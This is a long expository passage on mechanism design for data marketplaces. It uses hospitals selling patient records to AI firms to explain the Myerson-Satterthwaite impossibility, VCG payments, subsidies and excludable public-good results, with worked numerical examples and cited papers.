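A firm with a value of 10 expects to gain 4.5 if it is honest. If it claims 4, it gains 6 when the hospital's cost is 0 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3. A firm with a value of 4 expects to gain nothing if it is honest and to lose 1.5 if it claims 10. The hospital's incentives are symmetric. The firm pays the hospital directly, and only when it gets the records.

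The rule is Bayesian truthful but not dominant-strategy truthful. For example, a hospital with a cost of 0 that knew the firm's value was 10 would claim a cost of 6 to raise the price from 5 to 6.

Gaps between the possible valuations help because the platform has only one lie to deter for each type. But the prices also depend on the odds. Let $h$ be the probability that the value is 10 and $l$ the probability that the cost is 0. A hospital with a cost of 6 sells only to a firm with a value of 10, so it needs $6h$ on average. A hospital with a cost of 0 must receive at least as much, or it would claim a cost of 6. A firm with a value of 4 pays at most $4l$ on average. A firm with a value of 10 could claim 4 and keep $6l$, so it pays at most $10 - 6l$. Trade can be efficient without a subsidy if

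$$4l(1-h) + h(10 - 6l) \ge 6h, \quad\text{or}\quad 4(h + l) \ge 10hl.$$

With even odds, the left side of the second inequality is 4 and the right side is 2.5. If $h$ and $l$ are both 0.9, the left side is 7.2 and the right side is 8.1, so the platform falls short by 0.9 on average. The shortfall arises because trade is then worthwhile for 99 pairs in 100, so each side can exaggerate with little risk of losing the deal.

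Othman and Sandholm (2009) measured how often the impossibility holds when each side has only a few possible valuations, in *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* For a buyer with a value of 1 or 3 and a seller with a cost of 0 or 2, they drew 30,000 random pairs of probabilities and found that about 85% allowed efficient trade. Solving the corresponding inequality exactly gives 82%. They then gave each side between 3 and 10 possible valuations, spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and used linear programming to look for payments that allow efficient trade. The table shows the share of 5,000 random markets in which such payments existed.

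| Valuations on each side | Random probabilities | Separate bell curves for buyer and seller | The same bell curve for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 5 | 26% | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 32% | 14% |

If both valuations follow a uniform distribution, efficient trade is possible with up to four possible valuations on each side and impossible with five or more. With 20 on each side, efficient trade needs an average subsidy of 0.119, compared with 0.167 when valuations can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2013, *The bilateral trade model in a discrete setting*) also find that full efficiency requires a small number of possible valuations, and that the largest number that works depends on the prior.

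These figures make a data platform's prospects look better than they are. Othman and Sandholm note that many of the bell-curve markets passed the test because worthwhile trades were rare in them. The markets where trade was almost certain to be worthwhile became infeasible fastest, and a platform mostly attracts parties with good reason to trade.

A hospital's cost might take only two values if it depended on a single fact, such as whether existing patient consent covers the sale. But cleaning time and legal risk vary by degree. Asking hospitals to report "low" or "high" does not change this, because a hospital with a cost of 3 still has that cost and will pick whichever label earns it more.

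A small change in the distribution of values and costs can make exact efficiency require a subsidy. Suppose that nearly all firms have values of 4 or 10 and nearly all hospitals have costs of 0 or 6, but a very small number fall in between. By the formula for the minimum subsidy, exact efficiency would then require about 0.5 per pair. The three prices would still work without any subsidy. The rare firm with a value of 5 would claim 4, and the platform would lose only some of the gains on a few unusual pairs.

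### When one side's valuation reveals the other's

The theorem assumes that the firm's value and the hospital's cost are independent. That seems unlikely for patient records, since detailed records of rare conditions are both more useful to a firm and riskier for a hospital to share. A platform can exploit this correlation.

Suppose that a firm with a value of 10 believes the hospital's cost is 6 with probability 2/3, while a firm with a value of 4 puts the probability at 1/3. The platform begins with VCG payments, so the firm pays the hospital's cost and keeps the whole gain, which averages 6 for a firm with a value of 10 and 2.67 for a firm with a value of 4. The platform would like to charge each type that amount, but if the fee depended on the firm's reported value, a firm with a value of 10 would report 4.

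It bases the fee on the hospital's report instead. The firm pays 9.33 if the hospital reports a cost of 6 and receives 0.67 if the hospital reports a cost of 0, whether or not they trade. The fee averages 6 for a firm with a value of 10, which thinks a cost of 6 more likely, and 2.67 for a firm with a value of 4. The firm can't change the fee by lying, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. The fees bring in 4.33 on average, which exactly covers the deficit of the VCG payments. All worthwhile trades happen, and the hospital keeps the whole gain.

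Reny and McAfee (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, proved that a similar method makes efficient trade possible with continuous valuations. They require that a buyer with a higher value expect higher costs, and add a technical condition on the distribution of those costs. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, write out the payments. A firm that reports $r$ and does not get the records still pays

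$$\frac{P(r)^2}{s(r)},$$

where $P(r)$ is the probability, in the eyes of a firm with value $r$, that the hospital's cost is at most $r$. The denominator $s(r)$ is the rate at which this probability falls as the firm's true value rises while its report stays at $r$.

If the correlation is weak, $s(r)$ is close to zero and the payment becomes very large. In the example with four pairs, if the firm's two beliefs are 51% and 49% instead of 2/3 and 1/3, the firm must pay 127 when the hospital reports a cost of 6 and receives 118 when it reports a cost of 0. These payments are side bets on the hospital's cost, and the records being sold are worth at most 10.

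Even when valuations are strongly correlated, the bets are large compared with what they achieve. Satterthwaite and colleagues simulated a market with two buyers and two sellers whose valuations follow a normal distribution around a common unknown level. The expected gains from trade are 1.33. A buyer who fails to trade loses 0.57, and in the worst case the platform needs a subsidy of 1.87. A simple double auction in the same market loses about 8% of the gains and never leaves a trader worse off.

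The method also needs each firm's beliefs to reveal its value. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) shows how it can fail when they do not. Suppose some firms share the market knowledge of a firm with a value of 10 but have weaker engineers, so the records are worth only 4 to them. Such a firm expects to gain 1.33 from trade and pay 6 in fees, so it stays away. If the platform cuts the fee to attract these firms, the firms that value the records at 10 keep money it could otherwise have collected. In Neeman's own example, where two people decide whether to fund a public good, full efficiency is impossible if such a type has any chance of occurring, although the loss is small when the type is rare.

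Large bets stop working if traders dislike risk, have limited funds or collude. The platform must also know the correlation accurately, which is hard for data. It might estimate a correlation from thousands of similar sales, but a hospital archive is close to unique.

### Traders who do not value every dollar equally

The theorem assumes that each party is risk-neutral and that its valuation does not depend on its wealth. Garratt and Pycia (2015) drop these assumptions in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and find that efficient trade often becomes possible.

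In the simplest example, a trader with money $m$ has a payoff of $m$ without the good and $(1 + \theta)m$ with it, where $\theta$ is the trader's private type, so the good is worth more to a richer trader. Suppose the seller starts with 6 and the buyer with 18. They enter a lottery in which the winner takes the good and all 24 of the money, and the seller wins with probability 6/24. Neither can gain by lying, because the odds don't depend on the types they report. A seller of type $c$ expects $\tfrac14(1 + c) \cdot 24 = 6(1 + c)$, the same as its payoff from refusing. A buyer of type $v$ expects $18(1 + v)$, which is more than the 18 it starts with.

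The outcome is efficient in a different sense from the one used so far. When payoffs are not linear in money, adding up the gains no longer makes sense, so Garratt and Pycia require only that no other outcome be better for one party without being worse for the other. With these payoffs, money is worth more to whoever has the good, so separating the money from the good always wastes something.

Garratt and Pycia's general theorem assumes that the good is *normal*, meaning that a richer trader would pay more for it. Efficient trade is then possible for all but one division of the initial money, if private information does not affect the payoffs too much. Their mechanisms still rely on lotteries. In a later version, they report that realistic levels of risk aversion allow efficient trade even when the parties have a good deal of private information.

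The effect is probably weak for a sale between a hospital group and a large firm. A payment of a few million dollars barely changes how much either values an extra dollar, and Garratt and Pycia find that the scope for efficient trade shrinks as payoffs become closer to linear. The effect could matter more for a person selling their own health records, or for a start-up spending most of its cash on one dataset.

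### Selling part of the data

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes an indivisible good, but data can be sold in parts. McAfee found in *Efficient Allocation with Continuous Quantities* (1991) that efficient trade is sometimes possible when quantities can vary continuously, a result he recalls in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007). The theorem's indivisible good is a limiting case of his model, so efficient trade is still impossible in some markets with divisible goods.

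The example in which the firm values $q$ units at $\theta q - q^2/2$ shows where the line falls. Let $\theta$ lie anywhere from 7 to 12 and the hospital's cost per unit $c$ anywhere from 0 to some maximum $d$ below 7, with uniform distributions. The efficient gain is $(\theta - c)^2/2$. The platform uses Groves payments and charges each party the highest fee that its least interested type would accept. Substituting the gains into the platform's accounts and cancelling terms gives a result of

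$$\frac{(7-d)^2}{2} - (\theta - 7)(d - c).$$

The first term is the gain from the least promising pair of types, which the platform can always collect. The second term is a cost that appears only when both parties are better than their worst types. On average it equals $2.5 \times d/2$.

With $d = 6$, the first term is 0.5 and the second averages 7.5, so the platform loses 7 on average, as the earlier test found. With $d = 4$ it loses 0.5. With $d = 3$ the first term is 8 and the second averages 3.75, so the platform gains 4.25. It breaks even at a maximum cost of about 3.9. With $d = 3$ the efficient quantity still varies from 4 to 12 units and depends on both private types, but the platform can find it every time without a subsidy.

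The condition is therefore stricter than the one for an all-or-nothing sale, which requires only that the ranges do not overlap. Even the least interested firm and the most reluctant hospital must create a substantial joint gain by trading. Data may meet this condition when the seller has already prepared it and all the buyers have a serious use for it. The condition will fail if the hospital has to pay for a legal review before it can share any records, because some pairs would then do better not to trade.

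Fixing the price per record does not avoid the impossibility. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) considers a price set from outside and counts only the trades that both parties would accept at that price. The impossibility then disappears for a single item, but it returns with several units or several kinds of goods.

### Sharing by default

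The theorem assumes that the seller owns the whole good at the start. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that efficiency becomes possible if the two parties own the good jointly and one buys the other out. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) explains this result by identifying the valuation at which an owner is least willing to take part. For a sole owner, this is the highest valuation. For a joint owner, it is somewhere in the middle, because an owner with a high valuation expects to profit by buying and one with a low valuation expects to profit by selling.

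Hospitals and AI firms rarely own records jointly, but a standing licence could have the same effect. Suppose the hospital must share half its records unless the two agree otherwise. The firm's value for the full set of records and the hospital's cost of sharing it are each uniformly distributed from 0 to 12 and spread evenly across the records. Sharing everything is then efficient if the firm's value is above the hospital's cost, and sharing nothing if it is below.

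The least willing firm now has a value of 6. It is equally likely to receive all the data or none, so it expects to give up as much data as it gains. It is neither mainly a buyer nor mainly a seller, so it has little to gain by overstating or understating its value. The same is true of a hospital with a cost of 6. If the default share is $q$, the platform makes $12q(1-q) - 2$ on average. It loses 2 when the default is to share nothing, as in the theorem, and gains 1 when the default is half. Efficient trade is possible for any default between about 21% and 79%.

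According to Figueroa and Skreta, Segal and Whinston proved in 2011 that, more generally, efficiency is possible if the default equals the average of the efficient outcomes, which in this case is half.

A default works only if neither party can escape it. A hospital that already knows its cost is 12 would not sign a licence obliging it to share half its records unless the firm paid at least 6, and a firm with a value of 4 would not pay that. So the parties would have to sign before either knew its valuation, or inherit the licence from an earlier deal.

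### Trading two datasets at once

Figueroa and Skreta replace the single good with two, and let each party have separate private values for the first, the second and the pair. They find that efficiency depends on who owns what and on whether the goods are complements (worth more together than separately) or substitutes (worth less together).

| | One party owns both | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
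| Complements | impossible | possible for some priors |
| Substitutes | possible for some priors | impossible |

Two hospitals, one holding scans and the other pathology results for the same patients, fall in the top right cell. Suppose each wants the exclusive right to use both datasets. The scans alone are worth at most 3 to either hospital, the pathology results alone at most 4, and the pair at least 8. The platform can auction the pair to the hospital that bids more and charge it the other's bid. The auction raises at least 8, enough to pay 3 to the owner of the scans and 4 to the owner of the pathology results. Bidding honestly is a dominant strategy, and neither hospital does worse than if it had kept its own data.

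Exclusivity matters in this example. Without it, the hospitals could exchange copies and each use the pair. Each would gain at least 4 from the copy it received, so a fixed price would be enough if neither ever lost more than 4 by sharing. The exception is therefore most useful for rivals who want to keep the combined data from each other.

A hospital that owns both datasets and sells to a firm that needs both falls in the top left cell, where the original impossibility returns. Figueroa and Skreta's result in the bottom left cell does not carry over to a hospital selling copies of two overlapping archives. It requires that owning both goods can be worse than owning one, as with patents that carry maintenance fees, so that the owner is glad to part with one. A hospital that sells a copy of an archive still has the archive and still has to pay to store and protect it.

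### Who might pay the subsidy

An outside body could cover the deficit, but when both valuations are uniform from 0 to 12, a subsidy of 2 per buyer-seller pair would add only 0.31 to the gains from trade. The full subsidy does more harm than good if raising a dollar of public money costs society more than about 16 cents in administration and distorted incentives.

A partial subsidy recovers more per dollar than a full one. The Lagrange multiplier in Myerson and Satterthwaite's calculation gives the extra gain from the first dollar, which is 50 cents in this market, while the last dollar adds nothing. A subsidy of 0.5 recovers more than half of the 0.31 at a quarter of the cost of the full subsidy.

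A health ministry might subsidize the trade if it expects better diagnoses for patients, whose benefit neither the buyer nor the seller includes in their reported valuation. It would also have to guard against collusion between the two.

A platform could also pay the deficit from its own revenue. But a subscription charged to the same traders does not count as outside money, because a hospital deciding whether to join will subtract the fee from its expected gains from trading. The subsidy must come from customers who would pay anyway, such as firms that rent storage and computing power from the platform for other purposes. Such a platform might accept a loss on data sales to attract these customers, as it would an advertising cost.

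### Committing before the valuations are known

The remaining option is to ask only for ex ante participation, which is enough for the 1979 rule of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet to work.

Gollapudi, Kollias and Shameli (2018), in *Cost Sharing in Two-Sided Markets*, achieve dominant-strategy truthfulness under the same condition, but balance the budget only on average. Their model also suits data because a seller can serve several buyers at once, and its cost depends on which buyers it serves. They had in mind ride-sharing, where one driver may carry several passengers, and home rentals.

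The platform first works out the expected gains from efficient trade and divides them into a share for each party. It then uses Groves payments, and charges each party a fixed fee equal to the sum of everybody else's shares. With $y_i$ for the share of buyer $i$ and $z_j$ for that of seller $j$, a buyer pays

$$p_i = (\text{sellers' costs}) - (\text{other buyers' values}) + \sum_{k \ne i} y_k + \sum_j z_j.$$

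As before, Groves payments make honesty a dominant strategy and leave each party with the total gain minus its fee. The expected total gain equals the sum of all the shares, so on average each party keeps its own share and the platform breaks even.

Suppose one hospital can sell to two firms. Preparing the records costs it either 2 or 12, and supplying the second firm costs nothing more. Each firm's value is either 4 or 10. The cost and the two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be high or low. Serving both firms is efficient when their combined value exceeds the cost, and this rule yields an average gain of 7.5. The platform gives each of the three parties a share of 2.5, so each pays the remaining 5 as a fee.

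| Firms' values | Hospital's cost | Total gain | Each party's result | Platform's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 2 | 18 | 13 | −21 |
| 10 and 4 | 2 | 12 | 7 | −9 |
| 4 and 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 and 10 | 12 | 8 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 and 4 | 12 | 2 | −3 | 11 |
| 4 and 4 | 12 | 0 | −5 | 15 |

In the second row, the firm with a value of 10 pays 3, the firm with a value of 4 receives 3, and the hospital receives 9. In the last row, nobody trades and all three parties still owe 5. The second and fifth rows are each twice as likely as the others, and the platform breaks even on average.

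A party that knows its type before it signs may refuse to take part. A hospital with a cost of 2 expects to gain 7, but one with a cost of 12 expects an average gain of only 3 before a fee of 5, so it will refuse. Dividing the fees differently does not help, because the three fees must add up to 15 for the platform to break even. Two firms with a value of 4 will pay at most 5 each, and a hospital with a cost of 12 will pay at most 3, for a total of 13.

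Gollapudi and colleagues justify the weaker condition by how people use such platforms. A driver makes many trips, and the cost of each depends on traffic, weather and location rather than on the driver's permanent traits. Someone who joins for a year can therefore expect the good days to outweigh the bad ones.

A long-term platform contract could bind a hospital for the same reason. Suppose the hospital receives a stream of requests for different datasets, and its cost for each is equally likely to be 2 or 12, independently of the others. If the platform expels members who refuse to pay, a hospital that refuses gives up an expected 2.5 on every future request. One future request therefore outweighs the loss of 2 that the hospital expects when it learns its cost is 12. But once all the reports are in and the hospital owes 5 and gets nothing in return, it must expect more than two future requests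 to be willing to pay. If the hospital can't expect that many, the platform has to hold a deposit.

Under such a contract, the hospital must pay fees but never has to hand over records at a loss. A hospital that suddenly faces a lawsuit can report a prohibitive cost, keep the data and pay the 5. The contract is therefore easier to reconcile with privacy obligations than a licence that shares half the records by default.

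The contract covers only what is still uncertain when the parties sign. A hospital whose archive is in permanent disorder, with a cost of 12 for every request, would lose 2 each time and would never join. A firm that knows its products will always make little use of medical data would also stay out. If the platform sets its fees for the average hospital, those with lasting high costs stay out, which changes the gains it planned to divide. The contract suits a one-off sale of a whole archive even less, since the hospital has usually estimated the cost of the work and consulted its lawyers before it contacts a buyer.

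Members may also be tempted to trade privately. Gollapudi and colleagues choose the shares so that no group of buyers and sellers could expect to do better by leaving together, which economists call being in the *core*. This holds on average but not for every set of types. When the firms' values are 10 and 4 and the hospital's cost is 12, all three lose 3 on the platform but could share a gain of 2 by dealing directly. The contract therefore has to stop them from making such deals elsewhere, or at least make them pay the fee when they do.

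## One dataset, many buyers

Many firms can use the same hospital records at once, each extra copy costs almost nothing, and the hospital can withhold the records from anyone who does not pay. Economists call such a good an *excludable public good*. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, lists access to databases, recorded songs and cable television as examples. Theorems about public goods therefore apply to data, as do theorems about bilateral trade. The public-goods theorems are in one respect worse for a platform, because a deficit can arise even if the platform knows the seller's exact costs.

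### When no buyer makes a difference

Suppose a hospital owns one scanner, which is worth 2 to it, and three firms would each pay up to 4 for it. Selling it to one of them creates a gain of 2. If that firm had stayed away, another would have bought the scanner and the gain would have been the same, so under VCG the winning firm pays 4 and makes no profit. The hospital receives 4 and keeps the whole gain because no one can replace it as the seller. The platform breaks even.

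Now suppose the hospital must spend 6 to prepare its records, and the same three firms value a copy at 4 each. The efficient decision is to prepare the records and give all three firms a copy, for a gain of 12 − 6 = 6. If one firm dropped out, the other two would still value the records at 8 together, so the hospital should prepare them anyway. No firm is *pivotal*, because no firm's report changes the decision. If the platform charged a firm 1, the firm could avoid the charge by claiming a value of 0.5. It would still get its copy, because extra copies are free and it is inefficient to withhold one from a firm that values it at all. The firms therefore pay nothing. The hospital receives 12, the highest cost it could have reported without losing the sale, and the platform loses 12.

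With one buyer and one seller, the loss equalled the gain from trade, but here it is twice the gain. The firms' competition for the scanner raises money to pay the hospital, but they do not compete for copies of the records, so additional buyers only increase the loss. With a hundred such firms, the platform would owe the hospital 400 and still collect nothing from the firms.

If the platform knows the hospital's cost, it can pay the hospital only 6, but the firms still pay nothing, so it loses 6, half as much as before. Private values on the buyers' side are therefore enough to cause a deficit. With a single buyer, the platform could charge that buyer the known cost. With three, no one firm is responsible for the 6, and each adds only the cost of one more copy by joining. *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden, 1997) proves more generally that if the cost per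 user falls as more people use a good, charging each user the cost it adds cannot cover the total cost.

### The deficit formula

Let $W$ be the largest possible gain from trade and $W_{-i}$ the largest gain without party $i$. VCG payments leave party $i$ with $W - W_{-i}$. The trade creates only $W$, so the platform has to supply the rest:

$$D = \sum_i (W - W_{-i}) - W.$$

In the hospital example, each of the three firms adds 4 and the hospital adds 6, so $D = 12 + 6 - 6 = 12$. If the platform knows the hospital's cost, the sum includes only the firms, so $D = 12 - 6 = 6$.

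As with a single buyer, a rival seller reduces the deficit. If a second hospital could supply equivalent records at a cost of 8, the first would receive 8, and the platform would lose 8 instead of 12. Even with closer competition, the loss in this example cannot fall below 6, because the records cost 6 to prepare and the firms pay nothing.

| Market | Total gain | Buyers pay | Seller receives | Platform's loss |
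|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner worth 2 to its owner, three firms at 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Records with a private cost of 6, three firms at 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| The same records, cost publicly known | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| The same records, private cost, a rival hospital at 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Records with a private cost of 4, two firms at 3 and 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In the last row both firms are pivotal, since neither value alone covers the cost of 4. Each pays the part of the cost that the other's value leaves uncovered, which is 2 for the first firm and 1 for the second. The numbers come from an example in *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2025), in which two readers want a paper that an author could write. If all $n$ buyers are pivotal and the platform knows the cost, their payments fall short of the cost by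 $(n-1)W$.

Delacrétaz and colleagues explain the loss through *Lindahl prices*, which are personal prices at which every buyer wants the good and the seller is willing to supply it. If everyone knew the two values and the cost, the firms could pay 2.4 and 1.6, or any other pair of prices that adds up to at least 4 and stays within their values. The first firm's best price is 2, the second's is 1, and the hospital would like them to pay 3 and 2. VCG payments give each party its favourite price at once, and the platform pays the difference. The platform breaks even only if just one set of prices is possible. *When Walras meets Vickrey*, by the same authors, finds a similar relationship for ordinary goods, with one market price for everybody instead of personal ones. For the scanner, only a price of 4 clears the market, because at anything less all three firms want it.

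The problem remains even if honesty has to be best only on average. Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, prove an impossibility theorem for Bayesian truthful rules that includes Myerson and Satterthwaite's as a special case. The theorem has two conditions. The first, familiar from the two-party proof, is that each party might have no worthwhile trade to make. The second is that there must always be at least one way, and sometimes several, to divide the total gain so that nobody gets more than they add to it. When there are several, the amounts the parties add sum to more than $W$, so $D$ is positive. The hospital and its three firms could split their gain of 6 in many such ways, including ones that give the hospital all of it or none. For the scanner, only one such division is possible, because the firms add nothing.

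### A veto for every buyer

Full efficiency requires the platform to run a deficit. Without a subsidy, it has to accept a less efficient outcome, which depends on whether it can withhold the data from firms that don't pay. It may be unable to if buyers pass copies to one another or a regulator requires the hospital to publish the records. Every firm then benefits if the hospital prepares the records, whether or not it has paid.

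Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, when each person's value for a yes is private and independent of the others'. They prove under very mild conditions that the chance of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows. They also give an example where this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

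The virtual values behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem show why. For $n$ firms and a known cost $C$, a rule can do without a subsidy only if

$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_i \varphi(v_i) - C\Big)\,x\Big] \ge 0,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the hospital prepares the records. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the records cost 1/4 for each firm in the market. A firm's value averages 1/2, so in a large market the records are almost always worth preparing. But its virtual value, $2v - 1$, averages 0. The condition requires the average virtual value to be at least 1/4 over the cases in which the hospital goes ahead, and in a large group the average is almost never that far from 0. The table compares how often the records are worth preparing with the highest probability of preparing them that any voluntary, unsubsidised and Bayesian truthful rule can reach.

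| Firms | Total cost | Chance that the records are worth preparing | Highest chance of preparing them without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 99.8% | 21% |
| 100 | 25 | almost 100% | below 0.01% |

For any distribution, the average virtual value equals the lowest possible value. In a large market, a platform that cannot withhold the data from anyone can therefore collect no more per firm than the least interested firm would pay.

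In *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, Lehrer and Neeman (2000) explain that people who gain from a project understate their gains to pay less, and people who lose exaggerate their losses to get more compensation. Only the fear that a lie will stop a project they want holds them back, and this fear fades as the group grows and each report matters less. Lehrer and Neeman give the example of oil fields, which are efficient for their owners to run as single units. In 1975, more than a century after the first discovery of oil in the United States, as many as 60% of Oklahoma's fields and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully unified.

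When valuations are correlated, a platform in a small market can remove the deficit by making each firm bet on what the others will report. Lehrer and Neeman show that this fails in large groups if people's types are correlated only with those of their neighbours and the rule must treat everyone anonymously. A firm may know a good deal about two or three competitors, but it can infer little from this about the average of a thousand firms. They acknowledge that their result might show only the limits of anonymous rules. A platform that tracked who knew what about whom could do better in principle, but they expect such rules to be too complex to use in practice.

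The theorem requires the total cost to grow with the number of people, so that each must still make a significant contribution. This condition matters more for data than for oil fields, because adding firms to a data market does not make the records more expensive to prepare. Norman notes that if the cost stays fixed while the market grows, the market can approach the first best even without exclusion, as Martin Hellwig showed. The necessary contribution per person shrinks faster than the chance of being pivotal, so even a tiny chance of causing the project to fail is enough to make people pay.

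The recovery is slow, however. If the records cost 25 to prepare, the highest possible chance that they are prepared is below 0.01% with 100 firms, 74% with 10,000 and 98% with a million. A dataset of general interest may attract that many users, but records of a rare disease will not.

### Charging for access

These results change if the platform withholds the data from firms that don't pay. The sum in the condition then counts only the firms it admits. If it admits firms with values of at least $p$, the average virtual value per firm in the market rises to $p(1 - F(p))$, where $F$ is now the distribution of values. This equals the revenue per firm from an access fee of $p$.

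Dearden describes the trade-off in excluding some firms. If reporting a higher value raises a firm's chance of getting the data, the firm has less reason to understate its value. But every firm the platform excludes would have gained from a copy that costs nothing to make.

If firms' values are uniform between 0 and 1, a fee of $p$ raises an average of $p(1-p)$ per firm, which peaks at 1/4 when the fee is 1/2. Let $k$ be the cost of preparing the records, divided by the number of firms in the market. In a large market, the records are worth preparing if $k$ is below 1/2, but a fee can cover their cost only if $k$ is at most 1/4. If $k$ is 3/16, the lowest fee that covers the cost is 1/4, which shuts out a quarter of the firms. Those firms value the data least, so the loss is only a tenth of the possible gain.

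| Cost per firm | Gain per firm if every firm gets a copy | Lowest fee that covers the cost | Firms shut out | Gain per firm with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.405 |
| 0.1875 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.281 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | none | all | 0 |

The share of the gain that the fee preserves falls from 90% at a cost of 3/16 to 50% at a cost of 1/4, and eventually to zero as the cost rises further. A platform with healthy demand can therefore still face a cost too high for the fee to preserve any of the gain.

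Norman proves that in a large market no rule can do much better than a fixed fee. If the largest possible revenue per firm, the maximum of $p(1 - F(p))$, is below the cost per firm, the probability that the hospital prepares the data goes to zero as the number of firms grows, under every voluntary, unsubsidised and Bayesian truthful rule. If it is above the cost, the probability goes to one under the best such rule, and a fixed fee achieves gains arbitrarily close to that rule's. A firm might agree to pay more than the fee if its payment made the hospital more likely to prepare the data, but in a large market one firm's payment makes almost no difference to that, so the firm pays only for access.

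If the platform cancels the project whenever the fees fall short of the cost, the fixed fee is dominant-strategy truthful, never leaves a firm worse off and never runs a deficit. But it is not efficient, and the inefficiency persists as the market grows if the cost per firm does not shrink. If the total cost is fixed, the loss vanishes as the market grows. For example, with 10,000 firms and records that cost 25 in total, a fee of about 0.0025 is enough and shuts out one firm in 400.

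Norman's result suggests that a platform will not do better by selling a degraded version to firms with low values, as the marketplace of Agarwal and colleagues does, if the damage lowers every firm's value in the same proportion. In that case, a copy that is half as good is worth the same to a firm as a 50% chance of the full data, and Norman's model already lets the platform admit firms by lottery. When virtual values rise with values, the best rule never uses the lottery and gives each firm either all the data or none.

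The platform can raise more by charging different fees to groups of buyers it can tell apart. Suppose half the buyers are companies with values uniform between 0 and 2, and half are university groups with values uniform between 0 and 1. A single fee raises at most 1/3 per buyer, when it is set at 2/3. Charging companies 1 and universities 1/2 raises 3/8 per buyer. If the records cost 0.35 per buyer, fees can cover that cost only if the platform charges the two groups differently.

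A hospital that sells the data itself will charge too much. Norman shows that, when the amount of data is fixed, a profit-maximising seller prepares it in almost the same cases as a benevolent planner but sets the fee that maximises revenue. If preparing the data costs 3/16 per firm, the seller charges 1/2 instead of the planner's 1/4, shuts out half the firms, and achieves 60% of the possible gain instead of 90%. A seller that also chooses how much data to collect generally collects too little.

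To set any of these fees, the platform must know the hospital's cost. If the cost is private, the platform cannot promise a lower fee when the hospital reports a lower cost, because a hospital with a cost of 3/16 per firm would report 1/4 to collect the higher revenue. The platform can instead fix the fee in advance and offer the hospital all the revenue. If the cost per firm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, the best fixed fee is 1/3. It raises 2/9 per firm, so hospitals with higher costs refuse, and the rule captures 59% of the efficient gains in a large market. A platform that knew the cost and matched the fee to it would capture 71%.

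### Sharing the cost without knowing the values

To choose a fee, the platform has to know the distribution of values, which is hard to know for a dataset that nobody has sold before. The platform can avoid this problem by offering each firm an equal share of the cost. If some firms refuse, it divides the cost among those that remain and asks again, until everyone left accepts or nobody is left. A firm does best to accept exactly when the share is below its value, because the share never falls and refusing a share below its value can only lose it a copy that it wants. The firms that end up with the data together pay exactly its cost.

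With uniform values and a cost of 3/16 per firm, the first share offered is 0.1875. Firms with lower values leave, and the share rises to 0.231, then to 0.244, and settles at 0.25, the fee that a platform that knew the distribution would have chosen. If the cost per firm is above 1/4, the share keeps rising until every firm has left.

Economists call this the Shapley mechanism because the Shapley value divides a single fixed cost equally. Here the cost is known and is divided among buyers, and honest reporting is a dominant strategy, so the earlier objection that Shapley scores reward sellers for misreporting their costs does not apply. According to *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* (Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues, 2018), the mechanism has the smallest worst-case efficiency loss of any truthful, deterministic and budget-balanced mechanism for an excludable public good.

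Splitting the cost equally can still lose the entire gain from trade. Suppose the records cost 6 to prepare and three firms value them at 5.9, 2.9 and 1.9, a total of 10.7. Preparing them would create a gain of 4.7. But the third firm refuses its share of 2, the second then refuses 3, the first refuses 6, and the hospital prepares nothing. *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009) bounds the loss at $(H_m - 1)$ times the cost, where $m$ is the number of buyers that the efficient plan would serve and $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. For three firms and a cost of 6, the bound is 5, so the loss of 4.7 is close to the limit.

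No other truthful rule with a nearly balanced budget can guarantee even a small fixed share of the possible gain. Roughgarden and Sundararajan recount a proof that for each such rule there are values at which trade is worthwhile but the rule serves nobody. In these cases the total value only slightly exceeds the cost. The Shapley mechanism has a useful guarantee when the data is worth much more than it costs. If a hundred firms together value the records at ten times their cost, it secures at least 53% of the possible gain, whatever their individual values. Dearden proves a stronger result for random values and a fixed total cost. An auction-like rule that uses no information about the distribution of values approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers grows.

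Equal shares also work when firms want different amounts of data, if each further year of records costs more to prepare than the last. *Serial Cost-Sharing of Excludable Public Goods* (Moulin, 1994) starts from a rule for goods that nobody can be excluded from. Each firm names an amount, the group produces the smallest amount named, and all pay equally. Firms can't gain by lying, even if they coordinate, but one firm that wants little data limits everyone to that amount.

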